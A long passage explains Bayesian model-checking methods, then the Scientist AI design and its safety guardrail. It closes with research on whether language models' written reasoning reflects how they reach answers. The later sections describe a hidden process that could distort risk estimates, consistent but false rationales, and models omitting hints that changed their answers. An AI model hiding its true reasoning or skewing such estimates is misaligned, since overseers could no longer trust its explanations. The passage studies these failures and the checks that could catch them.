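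In the four-observation example, dividing out the average means that the spread is estimated only from the observations' scatter around their own average. The p-value is then that of the ordinary t-test, which is exactly uniform when the model is correct, so it can be arbitrarily small. For the ten observations with an outlier at −8, the p-value drops from 0.133 to 0.0016. Bayarri and Berger also prove exact uniformity at any sample size for linear regression with known noise, when the statistic is a weighted sum of the observations. Robins and colleagues prove approximate uniformity in large samples for a much wider class of models.

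The main drawback is that the analyst must know p(t | θ), the probability density of the statistic for each θ. This density often has no formula, and estimating it by simulation adds work and error. Reweighting also works worst when the model fits badly, because the ordinary and partial posteriors are then far apart and a few draws receive nearly all the weight. Bayarri and colleagues suggest shifting the draws towards the partial posterior before reweighting.

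A bad choice of statistic can still spoil the result. If T is the number of ones in a yes/no model, dividing out its likelihood removes all the data's information about θ and leaves only the prior. With a uniform prior and 90 ones in 100 outcomes, the partial p-value is 0.11, and more ones would make it lower. It measures only how high the count is relative to what the prior predicts. The ordinary p-value would be close to 0.5 and no more informative.

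Discrete data also cause trouble for conditioning, because few data sets may share the value held fixed. Fisher's exact test, which checks whether two yes/no classifications are independent, holds the totals for both fixed. In one setting, Bayarri and Berger found that it needed about 500 observations before its false-alarm rate at the 5% threshold was between 4% and 6%, while the partial p-value needed about 10. When both classifications were 90% yes, however, the partial p-value gave too many false alarms, because Bayarri and Berger had deliberately used a crude statistic.

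Their other proposal, the conditional predictive p-value, uses a summary of the data that carries as much information about θ as possible without involving T. The summary is the value of θ that maximizes p(y | θ)/p(t | θ). The analyst forms a posterior for θ from this summary alone, then uses that posterior to predict T conditional on the summary's observed value. In large samples the result agrees with the partial p-value. It is usually much harder to compute, because the summary's distribution rarely has a formula and the analyst may have to simulate data sets repeatedly until one has a summary close to the observed value. Bayarri and Berger recommend the partial version for routine use.

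### Simulating the whole check

Hjort and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its journal in 2006, leave the posterior predictive p-value as it is and find its distribution by simulation. Their calibrated p-value takes four steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior and simulate a data set from the model.
2. Fit the model to that data set as though it were real, and compute its posterior predictive p-value.
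3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Find the share of these p-values that are at or below the one for the real data.

The result is uniform by construction when both the prior and the model are correct. The method requires no formula for the statistic and also works for realized discrepancies. But the analyst must refit the model to every simulated data set. For Newcomb's data, Hjort and colleagues used 2,000 data sets with 2,000 simulations each, or four million simulations in total.

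Calibration can reverse a comparison between models. Hjort and colleagues reanalysed records of dippers, a river bird, that researchers had released and recaptured in the 1980s. One model had 12 parameters, with separate survival and capture probabilities for each year, and the other had two. Their posterior predictive p-values were 0.075 and 0.060, which slightly favours the larger model. Among 500 data sets simulated from each model, one from the larger model had a p-value as low as that of the real data, compared with 11 from the smaller. The calibrated values are therefore 0.002 and 0.022, which favours the smaller model. The larger model's p-values cluster more tightly around one half, so 0.075 is much more unusual for it than 0.060 is for the smaller model.

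The calibrated value depends heavily on the prior. For the asymmetry in Newcomb's data, Hjort and colleagues tried priors that carried the weight of different numbers of observations:

| Weight of the prior, in observations | Posterior predictive p-value | Calibrated p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.249 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 0.333 | 0.227 |
| 100 | 0.588 | 0.619 |

Hjort and colleagues regard this as correct, since they want to test the prior and the model together. Gelman's objection to recalibration applies in full if the prior was only meant to express vagueness. The method also can't use a prior that doesn't add up to one, such as a uniform prior over all numbers, because nobody can draw θ from it.

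Paganin and de Valpine (2023), in *Computational methods for fast Bayesian model assessment via calibrated posterior p-values*, cut the computation by a factor of ten or more. Each extra fit only has to show whether its p-value is above or below the one from the real data, so a short run of the sampling program, equivalent to 50 to 200 independent draws, is enough. They start each run at the θ that generated its data set, which avoids the usual warm-up period. They suggest beginning with 50 to 100 simulated data sets and adding more only if the result is unclear. For example, a calibrated p-value of 0.4, give or take 0.1, is precise enough to show that this check gives no reason to reject the model.

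They also draw θ from the posterior instead of the prior in step 1, so vague priors no longer cause trouble. The calibration is then only approximate, and its accuracy depends on how much the distribution of p-values varies across plausible values of θ. Hjort and colleagues considered this variant but rejected it because it would rarely produce a surprising result in their example. The discrepancy in that example mainly measured conflict between the data and the prior, which disappears once θ comes from the posterior. The variant is better suited to someone who wants to test how well the model describes the data and doesn't care about the prior.

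An outside reviewer could use double simulation without understanding the inference engine. The developer would have to let the reviewer feed simulated data sets into the system and collect the new simulations it produces after fitting each one. For a large neural network, refitting the model even 50 times may take too much computation.

### Going back to the random numbers

*Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (2025) proposes a method that needs only one fit. A computer simulates a model by turning random numbers between 0 and 1 into parameters and data. A uniform parametrization check reverses this process. It takes a posterior draw of θ and the real data, and recovers random numbers, called u-values, that could have produced them. If the model is correct, the u-values are independent and uniform.

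For the twenty outcomes, one random number gives θ, because the prior is uniform. Each outcome has its own random number and is a 1 if that number is below θ. To work back from the outcomes to the random numbers, the analyst draws θ from the posterior, then picks a random number between 0 and θ for each 1 and between θ and 1 for each 0. Long runs in the outcomes become runs of low and high random numbers, which a standard test for correlation between neighbours can detect.

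Using the data both to fit and to check the model does no harm here. If the true θ comes from the prior and the data come from the model, a posterior draw of θ has the same joint distribution with the data as the true θ, so the u-values behave exactly like fresh random numbers. This holds for any sample size, provided the inference engine computes the posterior accurately. Different posterior draws give different p-values, which the method merges with the Cauchy combination, a formula designed for dependent p-values.

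Since the false-alarm rate is known, an analyst can also control it while revising a model. They can set a total rate of 5% in advance and divide it among the rounds of checks. This addresses part of Senn's worry about repeated revision, but not the final model's stated uncertainty.

The u-values can also show which part of a model conflicts with the data. In Gelman's example, the prior for θ had a standard deviation of 100 and the single observation was 500. The u-value for θ is about 0.9999997, while the one for the measurement noise is unremarkable. The check would therefore detect the conflict with the prior, as Greenland wanted, and still show that the posterior accounts well for the observation, which was Gelman's point.

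A reviewer who receives only simulated data sets cannot compute u-values, which require both draws of θ and the procedure that turns random numbers into data.

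## The case for checking against data the model has not seen

An analyst can also avoid using the data twice by holding some out of the fitting. Moran and colleagues developed this idea independently of *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (Li and Huggins, 2022), and both papers prove the same result about false alarms. The method needs only simulated data and one fit, so it suits a reviewer who can't inspect the inference engine.

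### Holding data back

The procedure differs from an ordinary posterior predictive check only in which data go where:

1. Split the data into two parts, yobs and ynew.
2. Fit the model to yobs alone.
3. Simulate many data sets of the same size as ynew from the fitted model.
4. Find the share whose test statistic is at least as large as that of ynew.

In symbols, p = P(T(yrep) ≥ T(ynew) | yobs, ynew). Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check, and Li and Huggins call it a single split predictive check. It is also Box's prior predictive check with a better prior, since the posterior from the first part of the data acts as the prior for the second.

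If the model is correct, the p-value from a check on new data becomes uniform as the sample grows. The proof assumes independent observations and a statistic T that is roughly normal in large samples. In the ordinary check, which reuses the fitting data, the simulated values have variance 1 + r² in units of T's variance, where r² is the share of that variance the fitted parameters explain. The gap between the observed T and the fitted model's expected value has variance only 1 − r². With new data, the random variation in T is independent of the random variation in the fit, so if the fitting and checking parts of the data are equal in size, the gap has the same variance as the simulated values, 1 + r².

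Splitting the twenty yes/no outcomes in half makes the number of ones a usable statistic, whereas it could never fail the ordinary check. The first ten outcomes contain 5 ones, so fitting the model to them gives a Beta(6, 6) posterior. The last ten contain 2 ones, and 12% of replicated data sets have 2 or fewer. The last ten also contain only one switch, compared with the 4.2 expected under the model, and 4.6% of replicated data sets have one switch or none. The ordinary check on all twenty gave 2.9%, so the evidence against independence is slightly weaker after the split.

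The held-out check is also less stable, because its result depends on how the data are split. If the analyst fits the model to the last ten outcomes and checks it on the first ten, which contain two switches, 41% of replicated data sets have two or fewer. The theorem guarantees the rate of false alarms over many data sets, but two splits of one small data set can give very different results. An analyst who tries several splits and reports one can influence the result, so the split needs to be fixed in advance.

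### A normal model for Cauchy data

Moran and colleagues compare the holdout check with the alternatives using a deliberately unhelpful test statistic, the average of the observations. Under the model, the observations are normal with unknown mean and known standard deviation σ. The data come from a Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but produces enormous outliers. The average of any number of Cauchy observations is as variable as a single one.

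In the ordinary check, the posterior for the mean centres on the observed average, so the p-value approaches 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. In the holdout check, the averages of the two parts should differ by about σ√(2/n) under the model, where n is the size of each part. With Cauchy data, the difference does not shrink as n grows. For σ = 1 and a very vague prior, a check at the 5% level then rejects the model 74% of the time with 10 observations in each part, 91% with 100 and 97% with 1,000.

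Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary check would detect the problem if the statistic were the largest observation. But they argue that analysts often can't tell how strongly a statistic depends on the fitted parameters, and that the holdout check still works with a poorly chosen statistic.

Recalibrating the ordinary p-value does not help here. The exact p-value is always close to 0.5, but estimating it from R simulations introduces an error of about 0.5/√R. Recalibration ranks this estimate among estimates from simulated data sets, which also differ from 0.5 only by chance. The rank is therefore random, with a uniform distribution whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

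Gelman's example, in which recalibration turned a p-value of 0.486 into 3 × 10⁻⁷, seems to conflict with this, but that p-value was calculated exactly. When the single observation comes from the prior and the model, the exact p-value varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.003, so 0.486 is five standard deviations away. The difference from 0.5 comes entirely from the prior, which pulls the estimate slightly away from the observation. Recalibration magnifies this difference and so tests the prior. Estimating the p-value from 1,000 simulations would add noise of about 0.016, enough to hide the difference. Moran and colleagues let the prior's influence vanish, so only the simulation noise remains.

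*Posterior calibration of posterior predictive p values* proposes recalibrating with the posterior instead of the prior. The check then no longer tests the prior, but the average still has no power in this example. With exact p-values, this recalibration would return the original 0.5.

### Detecting overfitting

A model with enough parameters can fit chance features of its data that will not recur. Checking the model on the same data tends to miss this, because those data contain the same chance features.

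Moran and colleagues simulated 50 observations from a regression with 100 coefficients, five of them equal to 3.5 and the rest drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prior was normal with mean 0 and variance c, so a small c keeps the coefficients near zero and a large c allows a very wide range of values. They measured misfit with chi-squared, a realized discrepancy. When c was small, all the checks accepted the model. When c was large, the estimated coefficients were far from the true ones and the holdout check rejected the model, but the ordinary check and two recalibrated versions still accepted it. Box's prior predictive check also rejected it, but only at larger values of c.

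The choice of discrepancy helps explain this result. Chi-squared compares each new observation with the prediction from one posterior draw of the coefficients. With twice as many coefficients as observations, single draws can predict badly even if the average over all draws gives well-calibrated, very wide predictions. The rejection shows that individual draws are unreliable, but not that the posterior predictive distribution is wrong.

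Moran and colleagues' second study used 100,000 *New York Times* articles with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. In a topic model, each topic is a set of word probabilities and each article is a mixture of topics. For each of 1,000 articles, they estimated the mixture from half of the words and computed how probable the other half was under the model. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5 as they raised the number of topics to 1,000, but the holdout check began to reject the model beyond 200 topics. They attribute the rejection to memorization.

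The holdout check, however, also did not reject the model when it had too few topics. A model that is too simple for its data can spread its predictions so widely that new data rarely look extreme.

### The power of a single split

Li and Huggins worked out when this happens. If the wrong model can't match the long-run average of the test statistic, the power of a single split approaches 100% as the data accumulate. If the model can match it, the power of a two-sided 5% check settles at

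2Φ(−1.96/ρ)

where ρ compares how much the gap between new data and fitted model really varies with how much the model implies it should. In their simplest example, the data are normal, the statistic is the average, and the model assumes the wrong standard deviation. Then ρ is the true standard deviation divided by the assumed one.

| ρ | Power of a single split |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 (correct model) | 5% |
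| 1.5 | 19% |
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 84% |

More data do not improve these figures. An analyst who assumes half the true standard deviation gets a rejection only a third of the time, and one who assumes double the true value almost never does. The limit does not apply to the Cauchy example because the Cauchy distribution has infinite variance, which makes ρ infinite. Li and Huggins see some benefit in low power against small faults, since nearly every model has them, but a standard deviation that is wrong by a factor of two is not a small fault.

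Their remedy, the divided split, separates the data into k groups, runs a single split check within each, and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether numbers follow a given distribution, to check whether the k p-values are uniform. When the model's predictions are too wide, no single p-value looks unusual, but together they cluster around one half, which the test can detect. Li and Huggins recommend setting k slightly below the square root of the number of observations, so 5,000 observations would form about 65 groups. Under their conditions, the power then approaches 100% for any fault that makes the individual p-values non-uniform.

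They tried the three checks on arrival delays from 327,346 flights out of New York in 2013. A one-parameter model could match the average delay but not the long tail of severe delays. With a statistic calculated from the average, the ordinary check had no power to detect this fault, and a single split detected it about half the time. The divided split's detection rate soon reached 100% as they increased the sample size.

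Divided splits need a lot of data, because each group must have enough for its own fit. They are also sensitive to the prior. In simulations where the true parameter lay far out in the prior's tail, false alarms exceeded the nominal rate once the prior carried about 1% of the weight in each fit. With a single split, the prior could carry up to about 10% before this happened. Splitting does not always improve detection. In one simulation of grouped data, where the model understated the variation within groups, the ordinary check detected the fault more often than any of the splits.

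### Which data to hold back

For structured data, the data held out determine what the check tests. In Gelman's hospital example, an analyst would hold out some patients from every hospital to test predictions for those hospitals, or whole hospitals to test predictions for new ones. When Li and Huggins simulated groups whose averages did not follow the assumed bell curve, single splits that held out whole groups detected the fault more often.

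Analysts face the same choice with data collected over time. They can hold out scattered dates to test whether the model can fill in gaps, or the most recent stretch to test whether it can forecast. Li and Huggins fitted a more elaborate model of the flight delays, with terms for month, weekday and distance. The p-value was 0.63 for scattered dates and below 0.001 for the later part of the year. They also checked a detailed model of daily US births from 1969 to 1988, using the correlation between days up to 30 days apart. The model passed many of the checks when they held out scattered dates but failed all of them when they held out the later years.

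Splitting a dataset cannot reveal an error shared by all its measurements, as Newcomb's light measurements illustrate. Li and Huggins fitted the normal model to half of the 66 values and checked it on the rest. Using the standard deviation, they detected the model's failure with a p-value below 0.001, compared with 0.94 in the ordinary check. The outlier at −44 can fall in only one half, so the two halves have very different spreads. For the average, however, the p-value was 0.61 because both halves share the experiment's systematic error, which only a different experiment could reveal.

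### Leaving out one observation at a time

Holding out half the data weakens the fit, but leave-one-out checks largely avoid this by holding out one observation at a time. For each observation, the analyst fits the model to all the others and computes the predicted probability of a value at or below the observed one. If the model is correct, these probabilities, called LOO-PIT values, are roughly uniform. The analyst rarely has to refit the model for each observation, because reweighting the draws from the full posterior usually gives a good approximation.

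Tesso and Vehtari show that the values are dependent, although standard tests of uniformity assume independence. Each observation is left out of its own fit but included in the fits for all the others, so an error in the estimate of θ shifts many values together. The correlation between any two values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, but it still matters when the model has many effective parameters relative to n.

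Tesso and Vehtari measured false alarm rates by fitting a flexible model to data it could describe well, with 50 groups, 5 to 15 observations per group, and 5,000 simulated data sets per setting. At a 5% threshold, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave false alarms at most 0.2% of the time. The rate for the Anderson–Darling test, also a standard choice, ranged from almost zero to 5.6%. Tesso and Vehtari propose three tests that calculate a p-value for each LOO-PIT value, or for its rank, and combine the p-values with a formula that works even when they are dependent. The best calibrated of these tests had false alarm rates between 4.7% and 5.2%. The one they recommend for general use ranged from 0.4% to 6.8% but detects a wider variety of faults.

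Uniform parametrization checks, which recover the random numbers behind the data, gave too many false alarms in the same simulations, at rates from 6.3% to 10.7%. This may be because their guarantee assumes that the true θ is drawn from the prior, whereas these simulations used a fixed curve.

The new tests share a weakness with single splits. When the real data had lighter tails than the model assumed, their power fell to zero. They also assess each observation against its own forecast, so they are poor at finding flaws in how observations relate to one another, such as too few switches. A split at least keeps the held-out observations in order.

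### Generative models

Many systems that generate images or other complex data work in two stages. The first model summarizes each data point with a few hidden quantities, called latent variables, and learns to reconstruct the data point from them. Its prior for these variables is usually a bell curve, and sampling from that prior often produces unrealistic data. Developers therefore fit a second model to the latent variables that the first model infers from real data, and sample from the second model instead to generate new data.

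*Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (Dutta and Moran, 2026) adapts the holdout check to such systems by splitting the data into three parts. The first part is used to train the model. The system infers latent variables from the second part and uses them to simulate data, which the check compares with the third part. The check is named after the aggregated posterior, the distribution of latent variables inferred across the whole population of data.

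One test used a model with a bell-curve prior, fitted to ten-dimensional data whose latent variables actually formed two clusters. Data simulated from the prior almost always failed the check. Data simulated with the aggregated posterior passed, with roughly uniform p-values over 500 trials, even though the prior was still wrong. Passing therefore supports the complete procedure for generating data, but not the model's assumptions about the latent variables behind the data.

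The paper describes the special case of a model that has no noise and reconstructs every data point perfectly. Its simulated data are copies of the second part of the data, so they look real, and a system that only copies would pass the check. To rule this out, a reviewer also has to compare the simulated data with the training data.

The basic version also requires the first two parts to be much larger than the third, because it treats the estimates from them as exact. If the second and third parts were the same size, a check using the average as the statistic would give false alarms on the copying system 17% of the time instead of 5%.

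The theory also worked less well for neural networks. Dutta and Moran tested variational autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data. On simulated data with heavy tails, the p-values clustered near 0 and 1, possibly because of imperfect training, approximate inference or too little data. On daily stock-index returns and images of handwritten digits, the p-values were roughly uniform when the system reused inferred latent variables directly. Each study used one statistic, and for the digits it measured only how closely each image resembled the average image of some digit.

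### What counts as unseen for an AI system

All these guarantees require the holdout data to be independent of the fit. A statistician who splits a spreadsheet can be sure of this, but a reviewer of an AI system trained on much of the public internet usually can't. For example, Newcomb's 66 measurements appear in a standard textbook and in the documentation of R, a widely used statistics program. A reviewer could give a language model half of them and ask it to predict the rest, but all 66 were probably in its training data.

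Extending Li and Huggins's variance example shows what such contamination does. Suppose the training and holdout sets are equal in size, and a share λ of the holdout observations also appear in the training set. The typical gap between the two sets' averages is then multiplied by √(1 − λ), but the model's predictions about the gap stay the same, so the rejection rate becomes 2Φ(−1.96/(ρ√(1 − λ))).

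| Share of holdout data also in training | Rejections of a correct model | Rejections when the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 33% |
| 25% | 2.4% | 26% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 17% |
| 75% | 0.01% | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

At 75%, the wrong model's p-values are exactly uniform, so even a divided split could not distinguish it from a correct model with a clean holdout set. Contamination can also lead a divided split to reject a correct model, because it makes the model's p-values bunch around one half, as though its predictions were too wide.

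These figures apply to a model with one parameter. For such a model, a much larger training set would dilute the effect, since a few leaked observations hardly move an average over millions. Large neural networks can memorize individual records, so a reviewer can't count on the same dilution. Searching the training text for exact copies can also miss leaks. A published article may report the average of a data set without listing any of the observations, and if that average is the test statistic, training on the article leaks the value the reviewer meant to test.

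Data recorded after training ended are the safest choice, provided the system can't look them up during the test. But they test forecasting, and the flight and birth models show that a model can describe its own period well and still forecast badly. If a system fails on later data, the reviewer has to ask whether its theory was wrong from the start or the world has changed. Older unpublished data avoid this ambiguity, but they remain unseen only while the developer learns nothing from the results. If the developer adjusts the system after each reported failure and the reviewer tests it again on the same data, the system is gradually fitted to them.

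## The case for reading an AI system's reasoning as well as its predictions

Predictive checks compare predictions with outcomes, but for many important questions no outcome is available. Nobody can directly observe whether a company's executives believed their product was safe, and waiting for a catastrophe is an unacceptable way to test a forecast of one. Even where outcomes exist, the checks can miss errors in inference, and rival theories can predict much the same data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues therefore want people to be able to read the theory and the argument behind an AI system's answers.

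A model can also predict its data accurately without estimating what we want to know. A language model trained on human writing learns which sentences people write, including false ones, and it passes a posterior predictive check if its simulated text looks like real text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for a system that estimates whether a statement is true rather than whether someone would write it. The truth of most statements never appears in the data, so comparing simulated text with real text does not test that estimate.

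### A posterior over theories

The 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, a system designed to explain data without pursuing goals. One component generates theories about causes and effects, stated in ordinary or formal language. An inference engine then uses these theories to work out the probability of an answer to a question.

The system gives each theory a posterior probability that rewards both fit and brevity:

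P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

Here L is the number of bits needed to state the theory, so ten extra bits divide its prior probability by 1,024. To answer a question, the system averages the theories' predictions, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Suppose two equally short theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 40% chance of causing serious harm under one and no chance under the other. The system would report a 20% chance, whereas one that settled on a single theory might report zero.

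Bengio and colleagues expect the theories to be readable because the prior favours compact ones, built from simple mechanisms that each involve few variables. Users could ask for the justification of any step, and then for the justification of that justification. But they accept that the inference engine's answer to a particular question will "generally remain uninterpretable", although users could ask for more and more detailed explanations. Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still judges by intuition where a splash will land, and may be unable to explain how.

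The system may also never try the best theory, since it can't try them all. The paper suggests including every existing scientific theory among the candidates, so that the system at least tries the ones people have already thought of.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe the design in more detail. It has five steps:

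1. Software sorts the training data into facts and things people said. Direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. A claim that the Earth is accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025. The paper calls this step contextualization.
2. A neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate Q(y | x), the probability that statement y is true given context x.
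3. When a question comes in, a trained model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements that may help to answer it. If the question involves someone's claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true.
4. The Predictor estimates how likely the intermediate statements are, and how likely the answer is if they are true or false.
5. The system averages over these possibilities by sampling. It can return the intermediate statements along with the answer, as a trace for people to read.

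LawZero, the Montreal research organization that Bengio founded, is developing the system. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. A language model's probabilities instead describe which words are likely to come next.

With a single intermediate statement z, the average is

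Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) Q(y | x, not z)

Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail its next inspection, and the Explainer generates the explanation "a main cable has corroded". The Predictor assigns this explanation a probability of 30%. It assigns failure a probability of 90% if the cable has corroded and 10% if it hasn't. The overall probability of failure is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. An engineer who reads the trace can check the cable for corrosion.

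The 2026 paper also allows a fast mode, in which the Predictor answers directly without producing a trace. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a stricter design in which predictions must pass through a causal model that people can inspect. Reviewers who want to read the reasoning behind every answer would need that design.

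### The cost of a false rationale

The design does not require the Explainer to be honest. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover in computer science, which gives its arguments to a weaker but trusted verifier to check. Misleading arguments do no harm as long as the Predictor evaluates them neutrally, so the Predictor has to be trustworthy.

Bengio and colleagues argue that training penalizes a rationale that merely looks plausible, because the probabilities of its statements must be consistent with one another. If the Predictor's direct answer for the bridge were 12%, it would conflict with the 34% implied by the trace, and training would push the two numbers towards agreement. They conclude that training would penalize an argument that is plausible at every step but reaches a harmful conclusion.

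But the numbers in a trace can be consistent with each other and still be false. Lowering the probability of corrosion from 30% to 2.5% would make the trace consistent with the 12% answer, and the argument would read just as well. To rule this out, training must also penalize probabilities that the data do not support. The paper does this by requiring a training objective that reaches its minimum only at the exact posterior. However, a real network will stop short of that minimum, and the trace doesn't show by how much.

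Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network may contain beliefs that it cannot put into words, which would never appear in a trace. AI safety researchers call the general problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues claim to have only partly solved it. They argue that a hidden process could cause the kinds of harm they consider only by distorting many risk estimates in a coordinated way, and that training is very unlikely to produce a network that does this.

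### What the 2026 paper proves and assumes

The reply rests on a theorem about networks used with a guardrail, a filter that withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. A network is dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still increase the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit. The theorem states that

P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

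If the possible networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines. The result is reassuring only if C × R is small. The paper gives reasons to expect this but acknowledges that nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

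| Part of the argument | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior does not favour one future over another that the prior treats as interchangeable | Proved |
| After enough training, the Predictor is rarely confident where the exact posterior is not | Proved, if training converges to the exact posterior |
| The probability of a dangerous network is at most C × R | Proved, if C is finite |
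| C and R are small | Argued informally |
| The theories that best explain the data include facts about the world, not only facts about who said what | Assumed |
| The Predictor interprets statements as people intend them | Assumed |
| Contextualization | Requirements only, with no algorithm |
| A training objective that only the exact posterior minimizes and that ignores the consequences of answers | Requirements only |

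To illustrate why R should be small, the paper imagines a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Serious harm to many users might require the Predictor to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make any one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). The theorem doesn't assume independence, as the paper stresses, but this estimate does. A single misunderstanding of what counts as harm could cause all 10,000 errors, and if 1% of networks had it, the share would be 1%. The paper accepts in an appendix that dangerous networks could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the training objective.

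The theorem also measures danger by the exact posterior's estimate of harm, not by the harm that would actually occur. It therefore doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, which predictive checks may catch where outcomes are available. However, according to the paper, it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour that training ignored the consequences of its answers. A reviewer would need to examine the training process itself.

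The system is still under development. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to help train and evaluate the system's core components at scale.

### A readable hypothesis with an unexplained likelihood

Reviewers could read every statement in a trace and still not know where its probability came from. The twenty yes/no outcomes from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, with 7 ones and 3 switches, show why this matters. Take two hypotheses that anyone can read:

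- **Independent:** each outcome has the same unknown chance of being a one, whatever came before.
- **Sticky:** each outcome has the same unknown chance of differing from the one before.

Give both unknown chances a uniform prior, and let the first outcome under the sticky hypothesis be a one or a zero with equal probability. The likelihoods of the observed sequence are then

P(data | independent) = 1/(21 × 77,520) = 1/1,627,920

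P(data | sticky) = ½ × 1/(20 × 969) = 1/38,760

The data favour the sticky hypothesis by exactly 42 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the sticky one has a posterior probability of 42/43, or 98%. The last outcome was a zero, and the chance that the next is a one is 36% under the independent hypothesis and 19% under the sticky one. Averaging these chances, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses, gives 19%.

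Now suppose that a neural network estimates the likelihoods and makes the sticky hypothesis's likelihood 42 times too small. The hypotheses become equally probable, and the forecast rises from 19% to 28%. The trace contains the same two sensible sentences as before. Observing one more outcome would hardly help to tell the two forecasts apart.

In this example a reviewer could catch the mistake by calculating the likelihoods, but a theory about a disease or an economy usually has no formula for them. According to the 2025 paper, the inference engine itself may have to estimate how probable the data are under each theory. Bengio and colleagues see a benefit in this, because the system will favour theories that it can use. Quantum physics describes large molecules in principle, but working out its predictions takes too much computation, so the system would turn to chemistry. The same mechanism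 could also assign a low probability to a correct theory because the network fails to work out its implications. A reader would see the low probability, but not whether it came from the evidence or the network's limitations.

The prior can matter as much. If the sticky hypothesis had a description only 5.4 bits longer, that would cancel the 42-to-1 evidence for it. If each letter takes just under 5 bits, that is little more than one extra letter. Real scientific evidence is often much stronger, but the example shows that the choice of language affects the answer, and the 2025 paper leaves that choice open.

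Asking for further explanation helps only up to a point, because each new explanation comes with probabilities from the same network. Eventually, someone has to check one of those probabilities independently or take it on trust. The guardrail also relies on the Predictor, so an error in how the Predictor models harm could affect both an answer and the check on it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

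Critics also doubt that a system can learn causes from observation alone. Several causal theories often fit the same observations, and the usual way to choose between them is to intervene and see what changes. The 2025 paper responds that the system can suggest informative experiments for people to carry out. Fornasiere and colleagues add that when theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them instead of seeking an experiment to separate them. Averaging avoids false confidence, but a reader who finds a causal claim in a trace still needs to know whether it rests on evidence or mainly on the prior.

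### Does stated reasoning determine the answer?

Many current language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint led a model to change its answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

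Both models date from early 2025, and the test covers only one kind of unfaithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that faithfulness to planted hints is narrower than faithfulness in general, but also cites evidence that reasoning is often unfaithful when no hints are planted. Faithfulness also depends on the task. In its review of earlier work, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that chains of thought tend to be faithful when a model needs them to reach the answer. In other cases, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

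Researchers have several ways to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes asking for an answer without any reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a test that needs only ordinary questions. Researchers change the factor that the reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

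*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which information from the question should reach the answer only through the stated reasoning. The reasoning must include everything relevant in the question and be enough to determine the answer, and altering the reasoning must change the answer.

Scientist AI has an advantage here, because its slower mode calculates the answer from the probabilities of the intermediate statements. But it can still fail the stricter standard. The term Q(y | x, z) depends on both the original context x and the intermediate statement z, so information can pass from the question to the answer inside the Predictor without going through z. In the bridge example, the answer might depend on something in the context other than the cable, such as the name of the firm that built the bridge.

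A reviewer who can query the Predictor can test for part of this problem. They would ask for the probability of failure if the cable is corroded, then if it is sound. If the answers are 90% and 10%, the statement about corrosion affects the prediction, but if both are 34%, it doesn't, however reasonable the trace looks. To test whether the builder's name influences the prediction, they would change only the name.

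## What predictions reveal about hidden inference

A reviewer who audits a model by its predictions can judge the inference engine only by the data it simulates. Some errors in the engine distort those data enough for a posterior predictive check to detect them, but others have little or no effect on the data.

### Which part failed

Simulated data depend on the prior, the likelihood and the inference engine that combines them, so a mismatch with the real data may come from any of the three. In simulation-based inference, the engine is a neural network trained to infer parameters from the simulated data they produced. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to the method, gives two possible explanations for a failed check: the network had too few simulations to learn from, or the model can't produce data like the real ones. The p-value doesn't distinguish between them. A model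 that can't produce realistic data can also make the network's inference fail, because these networks behave erratically on data unlike any in their training.

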